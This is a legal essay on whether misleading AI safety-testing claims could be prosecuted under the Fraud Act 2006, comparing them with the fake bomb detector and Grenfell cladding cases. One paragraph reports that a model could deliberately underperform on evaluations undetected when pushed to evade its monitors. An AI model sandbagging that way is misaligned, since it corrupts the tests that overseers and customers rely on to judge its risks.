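# Misleading AI safety claims and the Fraud Act 2006: implied statements, omissions and proof of dishonesty

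## The offence of fraud and the safety statements at issue

The Fraud Act 2006 is the main criminal statute on fraud in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It replaced several older deception offences with one general offence, which a person can commit by dishonestly making a false statement, by dishonestly withholding information they have a legal duty to disclose, or by abusing a position of financial trust. The Act came into force on 15 January 2007, before anyone sold access to large AI models, but its wording is general enough to cover statements about almost any product. The companies that build these models now make many statements about them to potential customers.

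Some of those statements concern safety testing. Before a release, developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI run safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities, behaves badly or has safeguards that can be bypassed. They then report the results to customers, investors, officials and the public. A developer might win business by misdescribing its tests. Whether that would be a crime depends on the wording of the Act and on fairly technical facts about what a test result means.

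### The offence and its three routes

A person commits fraud under section 1 of the Fraud Act 2006 if they breach section 2 (false representation), section 3 (failure to disclose information) or section 4 (abuse of position). The maximum sentence for any of these after conviction in the Crown Court is ten years' imprisonment, a fine, or both. These sections extend only to England and Wales and to Northern Ireland, as Scotland has its own law of fraud.

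Section 4 concerns someone who is expected to safeguard another person's financial interests. The explanatory notes to the Act, the Home Office's *Fraud Act 2006* (2006), quote the Law Commission, the law reform body whose 2002 report was the basis for most of the statute. The Commission's examples were trustees, directors, agents, employees and business partners, along with other people who are not dealing at arm's length. A developer and a customer negotiating a price normally are at arm's length, so section 4 will seldom have much bearing on a safety claim.

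For fraud by false representation under section 2, the prosecution must prove that the defendant:

- made a representation, meaning a statement of fact, of law or of someone's state of mind, in words or by conduct;
- knew that the representation, which was in fact untrue or misleading, was or might be so;
- acted dishonestly, which means in a way that ordinary decent people would call dishonest, judged on the facts as the defendant actually believed them to be; and
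- intended, by making the representation, to gain money or other property for themselves or someone else, or to cause another person loss or a risk of loss.

A representation can be express or implied, and a statement or act can imply something without stating it. In the Home Office's example, a shopper who misuses a credit card represents, by handing it over, that they have authority to use it. The section covers representations that are misleading as well as those that are untrue, so it can also catch a half-truth, which is literally true but misleads because of what it leaves out. A representation can also be about a state of mind, so "we believe the model is safe" is at least a representation about what the speaker believes. Representations can be made in almost any medium, and the Home Office gives a website posting as one example. A separate subsection deals with statements submitted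 to machines, which would cover answers that a supplier types into an automated procurement system.

Section 3 has a different core. For fraud by failing to disclose information, the prosecution must prove that the defendant:

- was under a legal duty to disclose the information to another person;
- failed to disclose it;
- acted dishonestly; and
- intended, by that failure, to make a gain or to cause a loss or a risk of loss.

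The duty to disclose under section 3 must be a legal one, such as a duty under a contract or the statutory rules on company prospectuses. A general expectation that companies should be candid about dangerous technology is not enough. Section 2 requires no duty to disclose, so a developer that describes its tests misleadingly can breach it even if it was not obliged to describe them. A developer that says nothing will usually be safe from prosecution unless a law or contract required it to speak. The line between the two sections is not entirely clear. *Fraud Act 2006*, the guidance that the Crown Prosecution Service, the main public prosecutor in England and Wales, gives its lawyers, treats some omissions as representations, such as leaving previous convictions off an application form.

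Both kinds of fraud are complete as soon as the defendant makes the statement, or fails to make the disclosure, with the required state of mind. Nobody need believe the statement, act on it or suffer any loss. This deliberately changed the old law, under which prosecutors charged people with *obtaining* something by deception and so had to show that the deception had worked. Fraud also differs in this way from deceit, the civil wrong of causing loss by a knowingly or recklessly false statement on which the victim relied. If a customer's engineers realise that a safety claim is false and the customer rejects the deal, the customer has probably lost nothing and has no claim in deceit, but the developer's staff may already have committed fraud.

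Consequences still matter in practice. They affect the sentence and any compensation, and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) notes, in its passage on abuse of position, that an actual gain or loss often proves dishonesty. The CPS also tells prosecutors to establish exactly what the representation was and when the defendant made it. Its guidance on unsent statements is hard to reconcile. Prosecutors need evidence that the defendant communicated the representation to a person or a machine, yet the CPS also suggests that it may not matter whether the suspect ever sent an incriminating letter that the police found in a search. This difficulty could arise with a draft safety report, but not with one that a developer has published on its website.

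### Where developers describe their testing

The fullest account is usually the system card (some developers say model card), which a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. System cards have grown long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, runs to more than 200 pages and covers tests ranging from cyberattack skills to the model's own welfare. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate parts on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and safeguards, as well as a change log. The change log matters because a statement is judged in law as of the moment it is made, and the text of a card can change. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and altered it on three later dates that month.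 One change corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had produced.

The card builds on the developer's safety framework, a published policy on which risks the developer tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. A framework is partly a set of promises, and a reader who knows them may take the card as an account of how the developer kept them. In some places, these promises are now legally binding. According to a July 2026 summary by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, large developers covered by California's law must publish a framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

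Marketing statements are much shorter. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announces a newer pair of models, credits Fable with "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards to guard against misuse" and says Anthropic can offer it to all users because of those safeguards. This is ordinary marketing language and does not suggest dishonesty. It does show how much a launch page condenses, since the reader gets the conclusion in one line and has to look elsewhere for the tests.

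Business customers can ask for more information than the public gets. A bank or hospital trust about to build on a model may send the developer a questionnaire, ask its sales staff follow-up questions and try to turn the answers into contract terms. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in advice about exaggerated claims for AI, recommends that companies write warranties and disclosure duties about AI into their supplier contracts, with rights to audit the supplier and to terminate if its capability claims prove inaccurate. Few outsiders see these exchanges, but the developer's answers are the statements most directly connected to a payment, which makes them important for an offence that requires an intention to gain or to cause loss.

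Investors get their own documents, from pitch decks for private funding rounds to prospectuses for public share offers. A safety claim can matter to them commercially, since a developer earns nothing from a model it has to withdraw. The prospectus is a special case because statutory rules on prospectuses are one source of a legal duty to disclose, according to the Home Office notes.

The remaining audience is governments and outside testers. According to METR's summary of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories must send the European AI Office a report before they put a model with systemic risk on the EU market. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe any part that independent evaluators played. In California, large developers publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular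 summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI. These are foreign duties, but a customer in London can read whatever a developer publishes under them.

Testers depend on the developer for basic facts about what they are testing, such as the model version and which safeguards are switched on. Some testers are government bodies and others are private. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, for instance, includes external evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the government, and by Apollo Research, which is private.

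### How a safety evaluation works

An evaluation starts from a harm that the developer fears, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Nobody can test for that harm directly, so the developer chooses tasks that stand in for it. The developer then picks a version of the model, gives it instructions and perhaps tools such as web search, scores its responses, and compares the score with a threshold. In a test of dangerous ability, a model passes by scoring below the threshold.

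Safety tests can give mixed results, as Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos 5.1 shows. Anthropic used automated tests and panels of experts to judge whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. On two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treated any score above 0.80 as notable, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Another test measured whether the model could design DNA fragments that would get past the checks run by companies that synthesise DNA. The model met all the criteria for only one pathogen out of ten, and even the "low concern" level required all ten. The experts disagreed with each other: two chemistry specialists put the model's help on a par with a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it zero on a scale of nought to four. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed the threshold and applied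 the corresponding protections. People had to weigh this evidence to reach that conclusion, and they would have to do the same to conclude that a model is safe.

The result also depends on which version of the model was tested. Developers save snapshots of a model during training, and a later one may know more or refuse more than an earlier one. Unless it specifies otherwise, Anthropic reports results from the final snapshot. For much of its work on biological weapons risk, however, it used an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because testers learn little about what a model knows if it refuses to discuss a pathogen. Anthropic disclosed the choice and described the earlier version as representative. Testing an earlier snapshot is therefore not inherently suspicious, and for some purposes it is the better test. But the tested model is not the one sold, so applying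 the result to the product requires evidence, or an assumption, that the two are similar in the relevant respects.

The statement "the model refused" can be true of one variant of a model and false of another, even when both share the same underlying checkpoint. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by an outside group that tests models for biological risk, describes variants of OpenAI's model that shared a checkpoint and differed only in their safeguards. An early variant, which lacked the separate classifiers that screen biological requests, rarely refused to help in a test about evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused all along.

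Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out what a model can do. A tester who asks once, gives the model no tools and stops at the first refusal may find little. METR notes that, under the EU code, evaluators should have adequate computing power and staff, suitable access to the model (which may include a version with minimal safeguards), and enough time, with at least twenty business days recommended.

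The result of a safety test can depend heavily on how many attempts an attacker gets. In one of OpenAI's tests, automated attackers tried repeatedly to get GPT-6 Astra to give harmful help, and OpenAI counted the model as successful at a budget of *n* attempts only if it resisted all *n*. If each attempt were independent and worked with probability *p*, the chance of resisting them all would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent, the model would resist a single attempt 99 per cent of the time, all of ten attempts about 90 per cent of the time and all of a hundred only about 37 per cent of the time. Real figures will differ because real attackers adapt as they go, but a developer could truthfully report either the single-attempt figure or the hundred-attempt figure for the same model.

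A model may also deliberately underperform in evaluations. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this without detection when pushed to evade its monitors. This does not show that the model underperforms without such instruction, but it does make a low score on a dangerous-ability test weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability than the same score would be for a simpler machine.

Finally, safety results depend on the choice of tests. OpenAI built one set of benchmarks around cases that its existing models were handling poorly, and it warns that error rates on them are not typical of ordinary use. Other tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between recent models, and developers retire them. Anthropic's model scored within a range associated with concern on a test of running online influence campaigns, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the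 test seemed to have become too easy in this way and partly because the people being influenced were simulated. A developer that chooses hard tests will report more failures than one that chooses easy tests, even if its model is no worse, so a count of passes means rather little to a reader who does not know what the tests were. OpenAI also revised its account of GPT-6 Astra's alignment tests, which check whether a model respects its instructions and restrictions, to make clear that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

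### Prosecutions to date, and an invented case

No English court appears to have applied the Fraud Act to AI safety claims. Web and news searches on 6 December 2026 turned up no charge under the Act against an AI developer over such claims, though an investigation could be under way without publicity.

The nearest criminal cases are American, and they do not concern safety claims. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes a ten-count indictment, unsealed by prosecutors in New York in April 2026, against two former executives of iLearningEngines, a company that sold an AI education platform. They allegedly misled investors and lenders about the company's finances. *Evolution of AI Washing Enforcement*, by Cohen, Pérez Klein and DeNault, describes a case from a year earlier, in which the US Department of Justice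 charged the founder of an AI start-up with fraud over what he had allegedly told investors about its technology and what it could do. That case is closer because it concerns the product itself, but it is still about whether the product worked. In the UK, the law firm Slaughter and May has written about a civil claim against an AI company over deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok. The claim relies on privacy and data protection law, not fraud.

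There is no real prosecution to draw on, so this section uses a hypothetical one. While negotiating a £40 million contract, a developer writes, "we tested this model thoroughly before release and found it safe to deploy". The developer had run eleven safety evaluations on an earlier checkpoint, which passed them all, and a twelfth on the release version, which failed. It left the failed result out of the system card.

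## The case that the Act already reaches misleading safety claims

A prosecutor investigating that £40 million contract would not have to show that the customer believed the sentence about thorough testing. Parliament dropped that requirement, and the argument that fraud law already covers misleading safety claims starts with its reasons for doing so.

### From the victim's belief to the defendant's conduct

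The Theft Acts of 1968 and 1978, as later amended, contained eight separate deception offences. According to the Law Commission's *Fraud* (2002), the report behind the 2006 Act, each offence depended on what the defendant had obtained, such as property, a money transfer, services or release from a debt. Prosecutors sometimes charged the wrong offence, and some defendants escaped conviction because no offence covered what they had done. In *Preddy* (1996), the defendants had lied on mortgage applications. The lender's bank balance went down and theirs went up, but the House of Lords held that the credit in their accounts was a new asset that had never belonged to the lender. They had therefore not obtained "property belonging to another", and Parliament had to create another offence to cover such cases.

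The word "deception" also caused problems. The committee behind the 1968 Act had preferred it to the older "false pretence" because it directed attention to the effect on the victim's mind. That focus worked badly for credit cards. A card issuer pays the shop even if the customer has no authority to use the card, so the assistant at the till has little reason to think about the customer's authority. The House of Lords held that the assistant was still deceived, since an honest person who knew the truth would have refused the card. But the prosecution could fail if the assistant told the court that she would have accepted it anyway. The Law Commission concluded that the offence should depend on misrepresentation instead.

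Buyers of AI may be as indifferent as the shop assistant. A bank that has already chosen a model for its price and coding ability may file the answers to its safety questionnaire without reading them. Under the old law, the bank's indifference would have been a serious obstacle. It now matters mainly to the question of the seller's intention, because the defendant must still intend to gain *by means of* the representation. A salesperson who really believed that the bank did not care about safety could deny that intention, but the denial would be hard to sustain if they had answered forty questions about safety to stay in the tender.

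The Law Commission also decided that the victim need not end up worse off. It is enough if the defendant intends to get someone to part with money, and the Commission specifically wanted to rule out the defence that the victim got value for money. This matters for AI because most models on sale do useful work. A hospital trust might pay a fair price for a capable model and lose nothing, but a seller who lied about the testing to win the contract would still have intended to make a gain.

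Ministers and MPs understood the change in much the same way. In the Commons debate (Hansard, 2006), the Conservative spokesman Dominic Grieve said that, in his experience as a defence barrister, an astonishing number of fraud trials had failed long before reaching a jury. In some, the evidence of dishonesty was "manifest", but the prosecution could not show that the supposed victims had been deceived. The Solicitor-General, Mike O'Brien, promised that the new law would give prosecutors more flexibility to keep pace with technology.

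The Law Commission also proposed making it fraud to withhold information that another person trusted the defendant to disclose, if it was reasonable to expect disclosure, even where no legal duty existed. Parliament left this proposal out of the Act. If Parliament had kept it, a developer that stayed silent about a failed test while a trusting customer signed would have been much more exposed to a fraud charge.

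### How the wording widens the offence

The word "misleading" covers carefully worded statements. One of the Law Commission's examples was a swindler who gets goods on credit through a firm that looks genuine but exists only to obtain them. Such a person may avoid saying anything demonstrably untrue. The Commission thought a deception charge "may be possible" in these cases under the old law. The Act now covers them expressly. The developer in the invented case could perhaps defend every word of its sentence, since eleven evaluations is a lot of testing, but that would not help it much if the sentence left the customer believing that the version on sale had passed.

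Older cases show how little a person needs to say to make an implied representation. In *Williams*, which the Law Commission discusses, a schoolboy bought obsolete Yugoslav banknotes for £7, asked a cashier at a bureau de change to change them, and received more than £100. He had said nothing about whether the notes were valid, but the Court of Appeal held that he had impliedly represented that he believed they were. The Commission was not entirely comfortable with this, because one could equally say that he had merely kept quiet. But if a request to change money can imply a belief that the notes are valid, "we tested this model" can surely imply that the tests were of this model, or at least of one that the speaker thought equivalent. That would still depend on how a court read the words in context.

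Section 2 requires the defendant to know at least that the statement "might be" untrue or misleading. The Act sets no minimum probability, but the defendant must actually be aware of the possibility. The Law Commission avoided the word "reckless" here because in other areas of law it could cover people who had never thought about an obvious risk.

This could catch many people in AI, because evaluation staff tend to know the weaknesses of their own tests and write them down. An email that reads "we still can't explain the failure on the release version" would be strong evidence that its author and recipients knew an unqualified claim of safety might be misleading. However, the Commission said that a person who was aware of a small risk of being wrong, and for whom the risk was reasonable in the circumstances, could expect an acquittal because taking it would not be dishonest. Scientific uncertainty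 therefore does not make every confident statement a crime, though a developer cannot rely on it alone as a defence.

The statement does not need a particular recipient either. Besides the website posting, the Home Office's notes to the *Fraud Act 2006* give the example of phishing, in which someone emails large groups of people while posing as a bank. A system card also has no particular addressee, but that alone does not put it outside section 2. With a public document, it is harder to establish whether its authors meant to make money by the misleading part.

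The definition is wide enough that MPs worried about conjurors. Grieve raised them in connection with the offences of possessing and making articles for use in fraud. According to Hansard, another MP, Chris Bryant, replied that section 2 was more likely to catch them, except that a conjuror would probably be "honestly making a false representation". The same reasoning applies to commercial statements. Almost any that turns out to be wrong can satisfy the first part of section 2, so the requirement of dishonesty has to separate fraudsters from everyone else.

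The Ministry of Justice's *Post-Legislative Assessment of the Fraud Act 2006* (2022) drew on the views of police and prosecutors, who seem to like the Act's breadth. A City of London Police team called section 2 "a good catch-all for most fraud offences". An earlier review had found that prosecutors used the Act against wine scams, charity scams and people who recorded films in cinemas, and that cases had become easier to build once they no longer had to prove deception or actual loss. The CPS began prosecutions for 12,459 offences under the Act in the year to September 2021, but its examples were a text-message scammer and a romance fraudster, who are very different from a technology company with a compliance department. The same City of London team said that the real difficulty was proving intent, especially where fraudsters had set up "a veneer of legitimate business activity". Intent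 could be harder still to prove against an AI developer, whose business would be legitimate.

Sections 6 and 7 of the Act create offences that can be committed before anyone has made a representation. Section 6 covers possessing an article for use in fraud and carries a maximum sentence of five years. Section 7 covers making, adapting or supplying one and carries a maximum of ten. An "article" can be a computer file, and one of the Home Office's examples is a draft letter for an advance-fee fraud, so a doctored table of test results could also qualify. An engineer who altered the table so that the sales team could mislead customers with it might commit an offence under section 7 without speaking to a customer. Section 6 could also cover some draft safety reports that nobody has sent. The prosecution would have to prove an intention that someone should use the draft in a fraud, but it would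 not have to identify which fraud.

### The fake bomb detectors

Prosecutors have already used section 7 against people who sold safety equipment that did not work. James McCormick sold a device called the ADE 651 to security forces abroad, mainly in Iraq, where soldiers and police used it at checkpoints. The device was a swivelling aerial on a plastic handle, which he had based on a novelty golf-ball finder that sold for about $20. McCormick claimed that it could find explosives, drugs and people at long range and through walls, and that cards slotted into it tuned it to particular substances.

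It was easy to test. Computer scientists at Cambridge examined one of the cards for the BBC in 2010 and found only a cheap anti-theft tag of the kind shops put on goods. McCormick insisted at his trial that the detectors worked. The jury at the Old Bailey did not believe him, and in May 2013 the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison, the maximum.

Gary Bolton sold a similar device, the GT200. When the Thai government tested it in 2010, the device found the hidden explosive in only four of twenty attempts, no better than guessing. In July 2013 a jury convicted Bolton of making and supplying an article for use in fraud, and he received seven years in prison. Samuel Tree, who made another such detector, the Alpha 6, received three and a half years in 2014. His wife Joan received a suspended sentence for her part.

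These cases establish that a false claim about safety can be a serious crime under the Act even when the seller says he believed in the product and the customers are governments with their own experts. They are little help with borderline claims, because the detectors did nothing at all. The whole business was the fraud, and the device itself was the article for use in fraud. A language model is a working product, so a developer that exaggerated its testing would be selling something real under a false description. The building industry is a better comparison for that.

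### The products on Grenfell Tower

A fire in June 2017 at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. Sir Martin Moore-Bick, a retired judge, chaired the public inquiry and published its final report in September 2024. According to Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people*, he found that combustible products were on the tower because of "systematic dishonesty" by the firms that made and sold the cladding and insulation. He also condemned the manipulation of fire tests and the misrepresentation of test data. The inquiry made detailed findings about three manufacturers, each of which had described its tests differently.

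Arconic's French subsidiary made the cladding panels, which had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Builders could rivet the panels flat to the wall or, as at Grenfell, fold them into box-like "cassettes". In French tests from the mid-2000s onwards, the cassettes performed far worse than the riveted panels. The company did not give the cassette results to the British Board of Agrément, a private body that certifies building products, and the Board issued a certificate that described the panels as a whole much more favourably than the cassette results justified. The inquiry found that the company had deliberately concealed the danger of the cassettes from the market. Arconic rejected this, saying that its subsidiary had not hidden information from or misled any certification body, customer or the public, and that the panels were safe to use as a building material and legal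 to sell.

Celotex made most of the insulation. To sell its RS5000 boards for buildings over 18 metres tall, it needed to pass a large-scale fire test of a complete wall. The first wall failed in early 2014. The second passed, but it contained fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards at critical points, and neither the test report nor the marketing mentioned them. The inquiry called this a dishonest scheme to mislead customers and the wider market. Celotex replied that it had since overhauled its controls and marketing. It also said independent tests after the fire had shown that the wall described in its literature, without the extra boards, met the safety criteria.

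Kingspan's K15 made up a small part of the insulation on the tower. A wall containing K15 had passed the same type of test in 2005. Kingspan then changed how it made K15, and walls containing the new version did very badly in tests in 2007 and 2008. It kept relying on the 2005 result for years and presented K15 as suitable for tall buildings in general, although a pass applied only to the particular wall tested. The inquiry found that Kingspan knew this claim was false. The company acknowledged what it called unacceptable historical failings in part of its UK business. It stressed that the inquiry had not found them to be a cause of the fire, and that the cladding, which it did not make, was the main reason the flames spread.

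These cases closely resemble situations that could arise in AI testing. Kingspan's case is nearly the same as the hypothetical one, in which an earlier version passed, the version on sale failed and the company kept quoting the pass. The AI equivalent of the Celotex test would be to measure how often a model refused dangerous requests with extra filters running, sell it without the filters and publish the refusal rate without disclosing the difference. SecureBio's work on variants of GPT-6.2 Astra has shown how much difference such safeguards can make. A developer that gave an outside assessor its good results but withheld bad ones for a riskier configuration would be doing what the inquiry found Arconic's subsidiary had done.

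However, the Inquiries Act 2005 bars a public inquiry from deciding anyone's civil or criminal liability. To convict, a jury would have to be sure of dishonesty on evidence admissible in a criminal trial. The Fraud Act also applies only to conduct since January 2007, which excludes the earliest of these events.

The criminal case has taken much longer. The Metropolitan Police's *Investigation into Grenfell Tower tragedy* shows that detectives were examining fraud, among other offences, before the inquiry reported. The force announced on 30 September 2026 that it had given its full case files to the CPS, according to Reuters' *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026). It asked prosecutors to consider fraud and fraud-related offences alongside corporate manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter, health and safety offences and misconduct in public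 office. The files cover 54 people and 20 companies, Hits Radio reported, and the CPS has promised decisions before the tenth anniversary of the fire on 14 June 2027.

The police announcements do not name the suspects, and it would be a mistake to assume that Arconic, Celotex or Kingspan is among them or that the possible fraud charges concern product tests. The files do show that detectives who had studied the inquiry's 1,700-page report thought prosecutors should consider fraud charges. If the CPS charges a company or its staff over how they described a fire test, the trial would be the most useful precedent for AI developers. If it decides against fraud charges, the broad view of the Act will look weaker, though the reason might be specific to the evidence.

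### Where the comparison with AI weakens

Unlike most AI safety evaluations, the fire tests followed a fixed standard written by someone other than the manufacturer. Celotex and Kingspan used a large-scale test set out in a British Standard, BS 8414, which specifies the size of the wall, the fire and the positions of the temperature sensors. The criteria for a pass are published. A product might also have a certificate that anyone could compare with the advertising. So when a manufacturer said that a wall had passed, the claim had a definite meaning, and an expert could tell a jury whether it was true.

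AI developers mostly design their own evaluations, choose their own thresholds and decide what a borderline score means. No outside body set the score that Anthropic treated as notable on its virology tasks, and another developer could choose a different task or threshold without breaking any rule. Experts may also disagree, as they did about the same model's help with chemistry. In a trial over the words "found it safe to deploy", the defence could call a respectable scientist to say that the twelfth test was badly designed and that she too would have released the model, whereas such a witness would have been much harder to find for the ADE 651.

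This difficulty affects claims that a model is safe, which is partly a matter of judgement, much more than claims about its testing. A court can establish from logs and emails, without any agreed standard of AI safety, whether the developer tested the version it sold, how many tests it ran, which safeguards were on and whether it left out a failure. The evidence might even be better in one respect than in the building cases. The police are having replicas of parts of Grenfell Tower built, at a cost of £2 million, so that jurors can see what the building was like. A developer that has kept its checkpoints still has the model it tested, and an expert could run the twelfth evaluation again.

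The missing standard also makes some misleading claims easier to recognise. A builder who read that a wall had passed BS 8414 could look up what the test involved and which wall it applied to. The buyer of an AI model often has only the developer's description, with no certificate or published test method to reveal that the developer left out the one result for the release version. A prosecutor could argue that this dependence makes the omission more misleading, and more plainly dishonest, than it would be in an industry with common tests. But the argument works only if the developer's statement is definite enough to be wrong. "All twelve evaluations passed" is definite enough, but "safe to deploy" may not be unless the developer has said what result would have counted as unsafe.

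## The case that fraud law is the wrong tool for safety claims

Suppose the developer had written "all twelve evaluations passed" when one had failed. A prosecutor could probably bring that definite, false statement within section 2. Someone who favours a narrow use of the Act would still doubt that it belonged in a criminal court. The customer is a business spending £40 million, with its own lawyers and engineers. It could have asked for the test logs, made the statement a term of the contract and sued if it proved false. On this view, prison is for people who cheat those who cannot protect themselves, and a dispute between two companies over how one described its testing is a matter for the civil courts or a regulator.

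### The border between civil and criminal liability

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) starts from a similar position. In its guidance *Fraud Act 2006*, it tells prosecutors that the border with civil liability is likely to be an issue, particularly in cases under section 1. They should bear in mind *caveat emptor*, the principle that buyers must look after their own interests. They should also consider whether a civil claim, or the rules on advertising and other commercial activities, would be more appropriate. The CPS adds that "Not every advertising puff should lead to a criminal conviction". A puff is a boast that nobody would take as a statement of fact, such as "AI you'll fall in love with". The CPS also warns against using the criminal law to collect debts or protect companies' commercial interests.

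A bank in dispute with its AI supplier is close to the kind of complainant the CPS seems to have in mind. The product would work, the contract would have a termination clause, and the two sides would disagree about what "thoroughly" means. The police might reasonably tell the bank that this is a civil matter for its solicitors.

But the CPS's advice on which cases to prosecute does not change what the offence is, and the CPS qualifies it by pointing out that fraudsters prey on the vulnerable. *Caveat emptor* also never protected a seller who lied. It means that a seller need not volunteer a product's faults, so the buyer has to inspect the product or ask about it.

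The bank could run its own safety tests on the model and might discover that the safeguards were weak, but testing would not reveal that the developer had run a twelfth evaluation and left out the result. *Caveat emptor* is therefore a fair answer to a bank that complains the model was less safe than it had hoped, though a poor one if the bank asked how the developer had tested the model and received a false reply.

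### "Criminalising lying"

Other critics object to the Act itself. The criminal law scholar David Ormerod published an article about it, "Criminalising Lying", in the *Criminal Law Review* in 2007. He called the old deception offences "notoriously technical" and welcomed the reform. But he thought the new Act too broad, undefined and possibly unworkable, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 12 Key debates*, a guide for law students. Under the Act, a lie no longer had to succeed, so the offence consisted of a false or misleading statement and the state of mind behind it.

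Johnson and Rogers, in *The Fraud Act 2006*, gave examples of how much ordinary behaviour the Act could cover. A market trader shouts that his potatoes are local when he suspects they are not. A job applicant invents some charity work in India. A gallery advertises prints it wants to clear as "genuine Picassos". Each makes a statement that they know is or might be misleading, and hopes to gain by it. Johnson and Rogers doubted that the Act was meant for these people, and quoted a 1703 English court's view that the law should not "indict a man for making a fool of another". A product manager who calls a model "our most rigorously tested yet" but suspects otherwise is in much the same position as the potato seller.

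The objection that the Act criminalises lying is overstated in one respect, because a researcher who lies about a safety test to win an argument, with no money or property in view, does not commit fraud. The Act also changed the law less than it seems to for lies told directly to a buyer, because the old law already punished attempts. A seller who sent a customer a false answer could probably have been charged with attempted deception even if the customer saw through it. The Act did extend the law to statements that would have been too preliminary to count as an attempt, which might include a system card that a developer publishes before it is dealing with any particular buyer.

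The objection has more force in business, where almost every statement about a product is meant to bring in money. The requirement of intent therefore excludes very little, and whether a false statement is fraud depends almost entirely on whether it was dishonest. Johnson and Rogers compared a trader who oversells his product with a celebrity who waives his fee and falsely says that a charity changed his life. Both make false statements, and both intend someone to gain. Johnson and Rogers thought the trader might be guilty and the celebrity probably not, and that the only difference was how a jury would see their honesty.

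### Whether dishonesty is too uncertain a test

The Act does not define dishonesty, so jurors settle the standard at the trial, perhaps years after the statement was made. Johnson and Rogers argued that a defendant therefore cannot know in advance what standard he has to meet. Ormerod wondered whether juries would be harder on trades with a poor reputation, such as second-hand car dealers and estate agents, and the same concern might apply to AI companies.

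In 2007 the jury also had to be sure that the defendant realised ordinary people would consider his conduct dishonest. The Court of Appeal removed that safeguard in *Barton and Booth* (2020). An evaluator who leaves out a test because he considers it unreliable can still rely on that honest belief, but he can no longer escape conviction merely because he did not realise that ordinary people would consider the omission dishonest.

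While the legislation was in preparation, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights accepted that an offence based on dishonesty alone might be too uncertain to comply with the European Convention on Human Rights. But it decided that the fraud offence was not based on dishonesty alone. It said the Act "embeds dishonesty as an element in the definition of the offence".

The distinction goes back to the Law Commission's 1999 consultation paper *Fraud and Deception*, which opposed making conduct criminal merely because a jury thought it dishonest. The CPS and the Serious Fraud Office wanted a general offence of that kind because it would be flexible. The CPS argued that unfair prosecutions were unlikely, since its lawyers would need evidence of something improper, such as untruthfulness or concealment. The Commission did not accept that prosecutors' good sense could make a vague offence clear.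 It preferred to define conduct that was wrong on its face and to keep the dishonesty requirement so that people whom most of us would consider blameless could be acquitted.

That answer works well for "all twelve evaluations passed", because a seller who knows this is false has done something wrong on any view and needs an excuse. It works less well for "we tested this model thoroughly", where the speaker may know only that some readers might read too much into the words. Companies make statements like that every week. A developer's lawyer who is reassured by the CPS's remark about advertising puffs is relying on the same prosecutorial discretion that the Commission thought inadequate.

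### What later reviews found

Police and prosecutors approved of the Act in the Ministry of Justice's assessments of 2012 and 2022, which is strong evidence against Ormerod's fear that it might be unworkable. This is much weaker evidence that the Act gives honest businesses fair warning, because the people consulted in 2022 were police, prosecutors and other public officials who deal with fraud. When one police team addressed fairness to defendants, the main problem it raised was that sentences varied too much and often did not reflect the seriousness of the crime.

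The barrister Jonathan Fisher KC led the latest official review, the Independent Review of Disclosure and Fraud Offences, which produced *Fraud in the Digital Age* (2026). The LSE describes his remit as including whether the Act could keep pace with modern offending and whether civil penalties should play a greater role. He concluded that the Act was broadly fit for purpose and covered the vast majority of new forms of fraud, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The Fisher Fraud report* (2026). On this account, most trials will still depend on whether someone was dishonest and intended a gain or a loss, which Fisher evidently saw as less of a problem than the Act's critics did.

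Fisher was also critical of treating fraud as a private dispute. The Law Gazette reported that he warned against reinforcing "the historic ambivalence towards fraud as a civil matter" when he argued for keeping juries in serious fraud cases. He recommended doubling the maximum sentence to twenty years.

Fisher's report nevertheless gives the narrow view some practical support. His main concern was the volume of fraud, an estimated 4.1 million offences in the year to June 2025, much of it fairly unsophisticated. If investigators cannot keep up with that, a contested case about evaluation methods may look like a poor use of their time. The main proposals described by Simmons & Simmons and in Pinsent Masons' *Review urges UK government to reform disclosure and fraud offences* concern matters such as online platforms, information sharing and overseas fraudsters, not exaggerated claims by established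 companies.

One of the proposals, financial rewards for whistleblowers, could still affect AI developers, because an outsider would seldom learn about an unpublished test unless an employee reported it. Fisher backed such rewards, noting that 744 UK nationals gave tips to American reward programmes between 2012 and 2023. The review made 47 recommendations, according to LSE's *Dr Jonathan Fisher KC* (2026), and the government has promised to consider them carefully.

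### Would developers publish less?

The policy argument against prosecution is that it would discourage the openness that makes safety claims checkable. A developer that publishes a system card of more than 200 pages gives prosecutors far more statements to examine than one that publishes a single paragraph, and saying nothing is usually safest. Company lawyers might therefore cut the passages that outside researchers find most useful, such as borderline scores, disagreements between experts and guesses about why a test failed. Evaluators might also stop writing down their doubts, because an email expressing them could later help prove what they knew.

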